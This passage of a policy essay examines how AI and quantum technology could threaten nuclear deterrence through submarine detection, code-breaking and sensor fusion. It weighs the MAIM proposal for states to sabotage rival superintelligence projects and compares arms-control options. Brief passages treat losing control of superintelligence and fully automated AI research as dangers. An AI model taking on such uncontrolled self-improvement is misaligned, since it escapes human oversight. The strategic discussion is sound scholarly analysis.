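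China is also building a communications network protected by quantum physics. In quantum key distribution, two sides exchange single particles of light to create a shared key, and they can detect an eavesdropper because eavesdropping disturbs the particles. Krelina puts China's network at about 12,000 kilometres in early 2025 and lists the armed forces among its main users. The network could protect links between fixed command posts from a code-breaking quantum computer, though fibre can't reach a submarine on patrol. Krause, Peh and Warren also note, in *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies*, that hackers have broken into the ordinary equipment at the ends of such links, and that the NSA and its British counterpart see little value in the method.

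### How far a sensor can detect a submarine

Seawater blocks most radio waves, so radar that works well against ships and aircraft can't detect a submerged submarine. Low-frequency sound travels much further, but the ocean bends and distorts it, and commercial shipping adds more noise every year. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater.

A magnetometer can detect the small disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Quantum magnetometers measure this disturbance using atoms or defects in diamond, and are far more sensitive. The table shows how many sensors of each type would be needed to cover ten million square miles of ocean, using ranges from Krelina and from Krause and colleagues. For the conventional sensor, whose range is "several hundred metres", it uses 500 metres. It assumes that the circles covered by each sensor never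 overlap, so the real numbers would be higher.

| Sensor | Range | Sensors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional magnetometer | 500 m | 33 million |
| SQUID (a superconducting sensor) | 6 km | 230,000 |
| Quantum magnetometer at its theoretical limit | 10 km | 82,000 |

Extending detection range further gets harder because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the range requires a sensor eight times as sensitive. At a satellite 500 kilometres up, the field would be 125,000 times weaker than at 10 kilometres. Krelina therefore rejects the popular prediction that satellites with quantum sensors will make the oceans transparent. In April 2025 China demonstrated a sensitive quantum magnetometer on a drone. This could help find submarines near a coast, but it is far from being a satellite system.

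Quantum sensors are more useful where submarines have to pass through a narrow stretch of water. A line 1,000 kilometres long would need only 50 sensors with a 10-kilometre range. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they were noisy and partly because many had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open ocean. American submarines can reach the open ocean directly from both coasts, and Russian and Chinese ones tend to stay close to home, where their own navies can protect them. China has plans for magnetometers along the South China Sea, but these would help more with protecting its own submarines from intruders than with finding American ones in the middle of the Pacific.

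*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes searching for submarines with non-quantum sensors, using large constellations of satellites that carry radar and lidar. In some conditions, radar can pick up the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Lidar measures the reflections of laser pulses, and Pimpale writes that some frequencies can detect a submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Detection at that depth would be very difficult because water absorbs light. If it absorbed half the light every 20 metres, only about a millionth would survive the 400-metre round trip. If it absorbed half every 10 metres, about a trillionth would.

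Pimpale accepts that both methods would reveal a submarine only temporarily, and that underwater drones would then have to follow it. Today's drones have limited endurance and can't communicate secretly over long distances. AI could make them more independent, but they would still need power, and a drone that transmitted its position by sound might be detected.

### Combining weak signals, and the countermeasures

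AI could contribute most by combining weak evidence from many sensors. Suppose an area of ocean is divided into 100,000 squares, six of which contain submarines. Each sensor detects a submarine 80% of the time and gives a false alarm in 1% of empty squares. A single sensor would find about five of the submarines, along with about 1,000 false alarms. If the attacker counted only squares where three sensors agreed, and the sensors' errors were unrelated, the false alarms would almost disappear, but the chance of finding each submarine would fall to 0.8³, or 51%.

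A good AI system would do better than this crude rule because it would weigh the strength of every signal and follow movements over time. It would still have to balance missed submarines against false alarms. The defender would also try to fool several sensors at once, for example with a decoy that plays recorded engine noise and copies a submarine's magnetic field. The defender can also jam sensors, or sabotage those in contested waters.

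Quantum sensing can also help submarines hide. A submarine tracks its position by measuring its own movements, but the errors build up. Krause and colleagues give a typical drift of 1.8 kilometres a day, and cite research suggesting that quantum sensors could reduce it 50-fold. If the drift stayed constant, the error after a 70-day patrol would fall from 126 kilometres to about 2.5. The submarine would then need fewer satellite fixes, so it could spend less time near the surface, where it is easier to detect. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a complete quantum navigation system of this kind, though several components work separately.

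Decrypted messages could narrow a search but would rarely be enough to aim a weapon. Repair schedules and supply orders might show when a submarine was due to leave port, so that a rival could wait for it outside. Older messages could reveal patrol habits or details of the hull. But a submarine on patrol rarely transmits. At 5 knots, it could be anywhere within an area of about 270 square kilometres an hour after its position was known, and about 150,000 square kilometres after a day.

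AI makes mobile missile launchers, which Russia and China both use, easier to find. Satellites already collect more images than people can examine, and China displays its launchers in parades, which gives a rival plenty of training data. If a launcher drives at 50 kilometres an hour after a satellite last sees it, a missile that arrives 30 minutes later would have to cover an area of up to about 2,000 square kilometres, but only about 220 if it arrives after 10 minutes. Pimpale notes that a missile fired on a low path from a submarine close to the target could travel 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes.

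Cheap countermeasures can protect mobile launchers well. The defender can hang netting over roads, hide launchers in tunnels and build decoys, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's. In a crisis it could also attack surveillance satellites, although that would be highly provocative. But better radar coverage would remove some old hiding methods, such as driving at night or under cloud, so mobile launchers are likely to become vulnerable sooner than submarines.

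### Six submarines and one shared failure

Suppose a country has six missile submarines at sea and a rival tries to destroy them all at once. If each attack independently has a 50% chance of success, the chance of destroying all six is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If each has a 90% chance, it rises to 53%, leaving a 47% chance that at least one submarine survives. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. To have a 95% chance of destroying all six, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.1% against each one.

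This independence may roughly hold if the attacker has to hunt each submarine separately. But the submarines might all depend on the same transmitters, software or system for distributing keys. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one attack on these shared communications stops every order from getting through, and that the crews would not fire without an order. The chance of no retaliation from the submarines is then

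0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5⁶ = 11.4%.

| Chance of losing each submarine | No retaliation, if all losses are independent | No retaliation, with a 10% chance of shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 11.4% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 58% |
| 0.99 | 94.1% | 94.7% |

A shared communications failure matters most when the submarines are hard to find. If each submarine had a 0.5 chance of being lost, doubling the fleet from six to twelve would cut the chance of losing them all from 1.6% to 0.02%. But if they all relied on one communications system with a 10% chance of failing, the chance of no retaliation would only fall to 10%. A second communications system would help far more. If it also had a 10% chance of failing, independently of the first, both would fail only 1% of the time, and the chance of no retaliation from six submarines would be 2.5%. But if both systems accepted the same forged software update,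 the second might add almost no protection.

Letters of last resort have a similar effect to a second system, since a crew that loses contact may still be able to retaliate. A communications failure would then delay retaliation instead of preventing it. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack might be most useful for buying time this way while the attacker hunts for submarines and launchers.

Detections of different submarines may not be independent either. Suppose a new sensor has a 50% chance of exposing every submarine and a 50% chance of exposing none. Each submarine has a 50% chance of being found, but the chance of finding all six is also 50%, compared with 1.6% if detections were independent. An attacker who didn't know which case applied could not safely find out by attacking one submarine first.

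### Would a large AI lead end mutual deterrence?

Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, warned in June 2026 that AI could make a disarming nuclear strike feasible. The attacker would have to prevent launch on warning, meaning retaliation before the first warheads land, destroy the other side's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any surviving missiles. Its leaders would also have to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that the military tasks are physically possible but extremely expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold.

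The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the attacker wins on cost. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile's stayed the same, the defender would win. But that would be a hundredfold saving, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one. A tenfold saving would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and the missile could carry cheap decoys.

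Even a tenfold saving looks difficult on the article's own figures. At the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28–48% of spending, and sales and administration for 21–22%. If AI made all of that free, the remaining costs, mostly production, would still be 31–51% of the original total, so spending would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold saving would also require AI to cut those remaining costs by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale replies that many parts are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them. For example, a satellite's orientation sensor can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Larger savings are therefore possible, but only if AI also automates the suppliers' work.

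Winter-Levy and Lalwani are much more doubtful that AI will end mutual deterrence. An attacker would have to find nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once, despite the enemy's attempts to deceive it, and could never rehearse the whole attack. They cite the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Defence against surviving missiles is also expensive. Winter-Levy mentions proposals to spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

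Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises the argument of Edward Geist, of the research organisation RAND, that AI could act as a "fog of war machine". In his view, AI would make military deception more effective, and deterrence would hold because attackers would be less certain of what they were seeing.

Much of the disagreement is about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that if AI improved from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, it might outpace a rival's countermeasures and leave the rival dangerously exposed for a time. The rival would probably notice the thousands of new satellites and interceptors in the projects that Pimpale describes, which gives it some protection against them. It might not notice if the other side's AI suddenly became much better at analysing images and signals that the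 other side already collected. Better analysis can't create a signal that no sensor recorded, so this is a greater danger to mobile launchers than to submarines in the open ocean.

People also disagree about how much of a rival's arsenal an attack would have to destroy to be useful. The dominant view among academics is that destroying 90% would still end in catastrophe, because the remaining 10% could devastate the attacker's cities. The US government has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Its supporters would see military value in AI that found most of a rival's weapons, even if it could never find them all. Rivals would then have more reason to build additional weapons.

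The physical limits make Winter-Levy and Lalwani's view more convincing for submarines over the next decade. Pimpale's warning is harder to dismiss for mobile launchers, and for a country with only a few submarines at sea. A state with AGI might invent a new detection method, but it would still have to build the sensors, put them in the right places and persuade its leaders to trust them. Even then it might not attack, just as the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the several years after 1945 when it was the only nuclear power.

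### What quantum technology adds

Krelina, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2025, finds that research on quantum technology and nuclear stability is at an early stage and often speculative. Most of it concerns the United States and China, which are fairly evenly matched. Krelina sees a larger imbalance between India and Pakistan, because India has far more money and laboratories for quantum research. Pakistan could feel threatened by better Indian surveillance even if neither country had a code-breaking computer.

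Krause and colleagues ask whether a technology changes real or perceived advantages, adds uncertainty, or makes it harder for states to communicate. They expect Russia's quantum work to have little, if any, strategic effect for the foreseeable future. Russia's state nuclear company demonstrated a 16-qubit machine in 2023, when the national plan called for 30 to 100 qubits by 2024. Krause and colleagues worry more about China's quantum work, especially in communications and submarine navigation. Like Krelina, they doubt that quantum radar is practical, though its supporters hope it will reveal stealth aircraft.

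They think quantum-resistant encryption is largely solving the problem of code-breaking. That is reasonable for new messages on upgraded systems, but too optimistic for traffic a rival has already recorded and for equipment that is hard to replace. They see a much bigger challenge if China uses quantum computers to train AI faster and so speed up military decisions. The evidence for that danger is weaker, because no quantum model has yet beaten the best ordinary AI in real use. Ordinary AI could shorten decision times without quantum hardware.

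In the UNIDIR study, Wenting He identifies navigation without satellites, cyber operations and drones as promising military uses of quantum technology combined with AI. Navigation is likely to come first, because AI can already remove noise from quantum magnetometer readings and match them to maps of the Earth's magnetic field. Quantum machine learning might help both cyber attackers and defenders, and it is too early to know which would gain more. For drones, researchers are testing quantum methods for planning routes and coordinating swarms. Wenting He also describes a distant future that combines all three branches of quantum technology, with networks of quantum sensors sending data over quantum links to a quantum computer. None of the near-term threats to submarines depends on this combination.

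### Acting on a false belief

A state that wrongly believes its forces are vulnerable can become more dangerous. It might give lower-ranking officers authority to launch, in case a cyberattack cuts them off. It might make mobile launchers drive faster, or cut back on communications an enemy could intercept. Winter-Levy warns that such steps could protect the forces but would also make accidents more likely.

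Launch on warning is particularly risky. Suppose a country's sensors give a serious false alarm once every ten years on average, and its leaders would launch in response to 2% of them. The chance of an accidental nuclear war would be about 0.2% a year, or 6% over 30 years. A country that waited for the first explosions before retaliating would avoid this danger, but it can wait only if it trusts its submarines to survive. Even a false rumour that AI had found them could therefore push the country towards launch on warning.

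Krause and colleagues describe a wargame in which players behaved in much this way. Teams that had both cyber weapons and weaknesses in their nuclear command systems became overconfident in the cyber weapons and used them to make up for the weaknesses, especially as the crisis intensified. Teams with such weaknesses were also willing to give up some safety and control by relying on automation and "dead hand orders". A game can't show how real leaders would behave, but a leader might react to an imagined weakness as these players did to a known one.

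The opposite mistake is to believe wrongly that a rival is vulnerable. Krause and colleagues cite research suggesting that Russia invaded Ukraine partly because its leaders believed they had a military advantage. An AI system could encourage such confidence if it gave a precise probability of finding every weapon that had not been realistically tested. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty would accept this without question. If so, a mistake in the training data could lead the president to start a nuclear war.

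Expectations about future technology can have similar effects. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that both AI progress and beliefs about it affect the risks states will take when they add AI to their nuclear systems. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that if AGI threatens nuclear deterrence, countries will turn to high-risk strategies to preserve it. Some of these, including sabotage of a rival's AI projects, could begin long before anyone has a system that can find the submarines.

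AI might also reduce some of these dangers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) lists greater confidence in warnings among the possible benefits of combining AI with other new technologies. A system that correctly recognised a false alarm could give leaders a reason to wait. But Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, even when the machine gives a wrong answer with high confidence. International agreement is growing that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the nuclear-armed states have not agreed what this requires in practice or how to enforce it.

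## Mutual sabotage as a deterrent, and whether it would extend to quantum computing

A state that fears a rival's AI will expose its nuclear forces could try to stop the AI project before it succeeds. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed using that possibility as a deterrent. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If the United States or China made a bid for dominance through AI, the other would sabotage it, and expecting this should deter both from trying.

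The proposal concerns superintelligence, a higher standard than AGI, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A state might use such a system to invent weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, or might endanger everybody by losing control of it. Either danger would give rivals a reason to stop the project. They could begin by covertly interfering with a model's training and escalate to cyberattacks on data centres. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that the last steps could include physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

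Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics of the proposal and explain how it differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state following MAIM disables the dangerous project before it is complete. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the idea against seven general conditions for deterrence. Combined with the need to avoid a wider war, they come down to four requirements:

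1. Each state can see how far the other's project has advanced.
2. Each can damage the project enough to matter.
3. Both know roughly what would trigger an attack.
4. Both can keep any retaliation contained.

### Why a state might attack early

A state that expects to become permanently weaker may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. The stronger side can promise not to abuse its lead, but nobody could enforce the promise once that side was dominant, and later leaders might break it even if the present ones are sincere. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia, for example, would accept American assurances about the peaceful use of superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also consider attacks by a state that wants the advantages of AGI for itself.

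The strength of this motive depends on how suddenly AI produces an advantage. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compares two cases. If the benefits come gradually, the state that is behind would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If AI abruptly gives its rival a decisive advantage, attacking may look like the smaller loss.

Suppose the weaker state would lose 80 units of whatever it values if a rival became dominant, and its leaders put the chance of this at 30%. If it waits, its expected loss is 24 units. An attack would halve the chance but add a loss of 20 from retaliation and other damage, for an expected total of 32, so the state waits. It would attack only if it put the chance of dominance above 50%. If it would lose just 10 units from the rival's lead, this attack would never be worthwhile.

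The political scientist James Fearon thinks that nuclear-armed states have much less to lose from falling behind on AGI than the MAIM proposal suggests. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) that Perry World House and RAND commissioned. North Korea has only 7% as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous. In a crisis between nuclear states, the weaker one can raise the risk of nuclear war, so the outcome depends partly on which side cares more. If AGI does not change this, a nuclear-armed state that falls behind would be worse off but could survive.

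Fearon is persuasive about invasion, but leaders who believe otherwise may still attack. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, argues that expectations about AGI matter more for stability than its real capabilities. He advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war. Governments would find this advice hard to follow, because AI companies attract investors by making large claims. The newsletter Import AI describes a related dilemma, based on RAND's research, in which telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make war more likely.

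Sarah Kreps thinks a quick, open race might be safer because the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has. Miles Brundage answers that speed makes companies and countries neglect safety and security. Openness matters more than speed for the risk of preventive war, but a state that fears sabotage has good reason not to be open.

### Objections to sabotage as a deterrent for AI

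The proposal relies on states being able to watch one another's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether they can. Chips and data centres are visible, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and leave nothing for a satellite to photograph. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less computing power than competing American models. Spying can also be provocative, since an agent who monitors a project may be stealing from it too.

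When a threat is rare, most alarms can be false even if analysts are usually right. Suppose a rival is close to dominance in 20 of every 1,000 intelligence assessments, and analysts recognise 80% of these cases but raise a false alarm in 5% of the others. They will raise 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so a state that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about three times out of four. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They want states to agree on inspections and other forms of verification.

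It is also unclear how much damage sabotage would do. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an objection he made with two RAND colleagues in March 2025, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MIRI points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If an attack disabled 11% of the chips in a year-long training run, and the rest carried on at the same rate, the run would take about six weeks longer. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that large data centres are hard to hide underground and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They want deterrence to provide several years for negotiation, so a long delay would be useful even if sabotage never stopped a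 determined rival.

A state may also decide that it loses nothing by trying. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives illustrative scores for a choice between racing and holding back:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 1 |

Racing gives the state a higher score whatever the rival does, although both would score higher if both held back than if both raced. These scores leave out sabotage. Suppose the rival holds back but will sabotage the state's project with probability s. If sabotage only returned the state to a score of 3, the same as when both hold back, racing would still be the better choice unless sabotage were certain. This is essentially the RAND objection that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If sabotage instead cut the state's score to 1, racing would be worth 4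 − 3s, and the state would do better to hold back once s was above one-third. Even then, it would hold back only if it trusted the rival to do the same.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state that races anyway. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is plausible, but weaker than the claim that neither side would dare to race.

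The main proposed trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development without human involvement. A state could approach this in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. A foreign intelligence agency would struggle to tell whether AI was doing most of the research or all of it. MIRI adds that once research is fully automated, there may be too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a vague limit can deter, since American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response.

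An unclear limit works better when nobody is near it. US and Chinese companies are constantly improving AI, so such a limit gives each government many occasions to suspect that the other has crossed it. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also argues that nuclear deterrence worked because each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas MAIM requires each side to remain able to strike first. The temptation to sabotage would exist without MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, but a government that adopted MAIM would have to prepare attacks in advance and keep them ready, which could make a hasty decision more likely.

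### The same test for a quantum programme

Pruet and colleagues list code-breaking and quantum sensing among the advances that could upset deterrence, but neither they nor the participants in the MAIM debate apply the four requirements to a quantum programme. The comparison here extends their argument, using the estimates of hardware and attack times in the earlier sections.

| | Advanced AI project | Code-breaking quantum programme |
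|---|---|---|
| What a rival can see | Large data centres with heavy demand for power and cooling | Perhaps one laboratory and some unusual purchases |
| Concentration of equipment | Many sites, with interchangeable chips | Probably a few machines built from specialised parts |
| Recovery after sabotage | Staff can restore a saved copy of the model | Engineers must repair or rebuild the machine |
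| Hiding success | Difficult once the state uses it for new weapons or rapid growth | Easier, because the owner can read messages silently |
| Defence without sabotage | No general remedy | Quantum-resistant encryption protects new messages |

A quantum programme would be harder to detect. The lowest estimates for breaking encryption are roughly 10,000 to 30,000 physical qubits, and a machine of that size might fit in one building. Orders for special lasers or refrigerators, or a group of physicists who suddenly stopped publishing, could reveal it, but these clues would fit a chemistry project equally well. If analysts recognised only 30% of real cases and raised as many false alarms as before, just 11% of their alarms would be correct.

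A mathematical attack discovered by AI would leave even fewer traces. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make major discoveries inside a data centre without outsiders being able to observe them. They mention that people have hidden such a discovery before, when GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography years before outside researchers published it.

A saboteur who found the quantum computer, however, could do a lot of damage. Perhaps only a few specialised suppliers make the refrigerators, lasers or control electronics, and the builders can't restore a broken machine from a backup. The attacker might not need to break it. If interference reduced Λ, the factor by which each enlargement of a surface code cuts errors, from 4 to 3, logical errors at distance 23 would become about 27 times as common. The operators would probably notice, since they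 measure errors constantly, but they might spend months looking for an ordinary fault.

The trigger for sabotage looks clearer for quantum computing than for AI, because a quantum computer either can or cannot recover a particular key in a given time. Outsiders would still struggle to tell when a machine had reached that point. The number of qubits needed keeps falling, so a better algorithm or error-correcting code could make a machine that looks harmless dangerous. Its owner could also switch it from chemistry to code-breaking by changing the program.

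Secrecy is the greatest obstacle to extending this kind of deterrence to quantum computing. Deterrence requires each side to know that the other is watching and may act. The owner of a code-breaking machine wants to keep it secret, because targets that learned of it would change their encryption. A rival that discovered it would also have reasons to stay silent, since a public threat could reveal a spy and prompt the owner to move the machine. The rival might do better to feed false messages into the channels the machine can read.

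Secrecy could help contain retaliation. A government whose hidden machine failed might not complain, because a complaint would reveal what it had been doing. Hendrycks and Khoja note that MAIM can work without proof of who carried out an attack. But other states can't learn from silent sabotage which projects are unacceptable, so it hinders the targeted programme without deterring later ones. An attack on an intelligence agency could also provoke a stronger response than interference with a private company.

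Sabotage is also less necessary against a quantum computer. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to act early if it believes it has time to prepare an answer to a new technology. New encryption already provides much of the answer to quantum code-breaking. A state that replaces its old encryption doesn't have to find the enemy's machine or guess when it will be finished. Some sabotage of quantum projects is plausible, but it would probably be ordinary covert action rather than part of a stable system of mutual deterrence.

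### Uncertainty about AI and quantum computing at once

A second threatening technology can make leaders more afraid while giving them less reason to attack the first. In the earlier example, a rival had a 30% chance of achieving dominance through AI, and an attack that cost 20 would reduce the expected loss by 12. Suppose the state also sees an independent 30% chance that the rival will achieve dominance through a code-breaking quantum computer, and thinks that this would be just as bad and that facing both would be no worse than facing one. The chance that the rival succeeds with at least one is 51%, so the expected loss from waiting rises from 24 to about 41. But an attack that halves only the AI risk still leaves a 40.5% chance of rival dominance, so it reduces the expected loss by 8.4 instead of 12.

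The result changes if the state expects a successful AI project to deliver the quantum computer too. Suppose it thinks it would lose 140 units, instead of 80, if a rival had both. Halving the chance of AI success would then reduce its expected loss by 21 units, slightly more than it would lose by carrying out the attack, so it attacks. Even an exaggerated belief that AI will quickly solve quantum engineering could therefore make data centres more tempting targets.

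| What the state believes | Expected loss avoided by attacking the AI project | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Only AI threatens it | 12 | 20 |
| AI and quantum computing threaten it separately | 8.4 | 20 |
| AI will also deliver the quantum computer | 21 | 20 |

Uncertainty can encourage caution in other ways. A state that is losing in AI may not see its position as permanently lost if it hopes to catch up through quantum technology. It may also hesitate to attack if it suspects that its rival can already read its orders and would learn of the attack in advance. But if it thinks the rival's code-breaking machine is still unfinished, it might attack while it can still plan in secret.

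### What the United States and China are doing

If both governments believed that dominance was close, they would probably threaten each other's AI projects openly, disperse their own, and hide their most important work. There is little public sign of this. According to Mazarr, American officials think they are ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as building the best model. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, noting that the countries are probably only months apart, which makes a decisive lead less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that fully automated research could turn a small lead into an enormous one.

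AI companies also behave as if they do not expect a determined attack. *Against racing to AGI* describes a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. People generally put the companies at level two or three. Weak security makes sabotage easier, but it also lets a rival steal a model and catch up, which may reduce the rival's need to attack. Stealing the design of a quantum computer would help less, because the thief would still have to build the machine.

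The race has physical and financial limits too. The Hoover Institution (2026) mentions shortages of elite engineers and electricians, and questions whether capital markets can finance up to $9 trillion of spending over five years. It does not list regulation as a constraint in the United States. Such a large build-up is easy to see, which suits the MAIM argument, but it also means an attacker must destroy more sites.

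To slow China, the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and in September 2024 its Commerce Department also introduced controls on quantum computers and some of their components. These measures support a modest version of the argument, in which a state accepts costs to keep a technology from its rival. But an export ban is far less dangerous than sabotage. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also doubt that the chip controls can prevent rough parity, citing DeepSeek's continued progress.

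China plans a state-backed fund of one trillion yuan (about $140 billion) that would support quantum computing among other technologies, according to OODA Loop's *China's quantum leap could crack US nuclear deterrence*. In the same article, Jesse Van Griensven of the quantum company EigenQ warns that quantum machines could return the United States "to the Stone Age" by disabling power grids and military networks. Shor's algorithm could not do this by itself, since an attacker would still have to get forged software into a power station and make it cause damage.

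The United States supports quantum computing through programmes such as DARPA's review of company plans, and IBM publishes the dates and sizes of its future machines. A company that expected sabotage would probably not publish such a schedule. The public record cannot rule out secret government programmes or secret sabotage. However, a system of deterrence would have to be at least partly public to work, and the record shows no such system between the two governments.

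During its conflict with the United States in March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. This shows that data centres can become targets in a war that began for other reasons, but it is weak evidence that a major power would start a war to stop AGI.

### Limits, inspections, hotlines and shared encryption

RAND describes the race to AGI as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each country races because it fears the other will. An agreement could help both if each could detect the other's cheating. MIRI suggests setting the limit much earlier than automated research, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are easier to monitor than automated research, but such an early limit would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

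A limit on the size of quantum computers would quickly become outdated. In 2025, a ceiling of 100,000 physical qubits would have seemed low enough to protect RSA-2048, because the leading estimate was that breaking it would take just under a million qubits on a superconducting grid. By late 2026, a machine with fewer than 25,000 cat qubits might be enough. Negotiators could set a much lower ceiling, but this would also block some valuable chemistry research, and a secret laboratory could ignore it.

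Vaynman and Volpe say that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look alike and are spread through the whole economy. Inspectors who examined an advanced AI model might learn its algorithms, its training data and the weaknesses of military systems that use it, whereas a visit to a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's other weapons.

Quantum computing is easier to inspect in one respect, because there are few large machines and they are still largely separate from other military systems. Inspectors could count qubits and measure error rates without reading anyone's messages. But they could not tell what a machine would be used for after they left. They could also visit only the sites they knew about, so inspection could reassure a rival about declared machines but would do much less about hidden ones.

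Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems easier to distinguish from civilian ones, for example by using different hardware. Governments have created such differences before. By the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union were putting nuclear missiles in buried silos, while space rockets stayed on open launch pads. This approach might work for some AI weapons, but a code-breaking agency has no reason to mark its quantum computer as military.

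Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspection. MIRI finds this circular, since a state needs good information about a particular project before it can credibly threaten it. Governments could start with a less intrusive measure suggested by Pruet and colleagues, which is to measure how much AI output a country can produce and how quickly it could redirect its computing in an emergency. Sharing these figures would not reveal a secret breakthrough, but it could make an ordinary expansion look less like preparation for war.

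A crisis hotline is cheaper and requires less trust. It could help if a training run failed for unknown reasons and one side suspected sabotage, or if a vague warning about encryption caused alarm. It cannot prove that a denial is true, and *Against racing to AGI* warns that faster military decisions could leave too little time for a call. The line also has to stay secure when both governments doubt their encryption. They can exchange symmetric keys by courier, so the line does not have to depend on public-key methods. The 1963 Washington–Moscow hotline used key tapes that each side delivered through its embassy.

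Shared defensive encryption does more against quantum code-breaking because it reduces what the code-breaker can gain. If governments use strong quantum-resistant methods, a rival's machine becomes less valuable even if they don't know it exists. In the earlier example, a state loses 20 units by attacking the machine, so an attack could never be worthwhile if the machine would do less harm than that. Encryption also works without an agreement, since a state can protect its own messages even if its rival refuses to do the same. It does not protect messages that the rival has already recorded.

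Replacing vulnerable ciphers fits what Mueller recommends for AI. He notes that many ways of making a country more resilient pose little or no threat to others. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes protecting AI infrastructure and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Such promises would be easier to believe if each country could survive the other breaking them. However, no defence against AI is as specific as replacing a vulnerable cipher.

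Intelligence agencies are likely to resist sharing the best defences, because they want their own government to have unbreakable encryption and its rivals to keep using methods the agencies can break. Publishing a standard and its security analysis gives up part of that advantage, and a rival may still suspect a hidden flaw. Governments could reduce this suspicion by letting foreign experts test the methods and by using the same methods to protect their own secrets.
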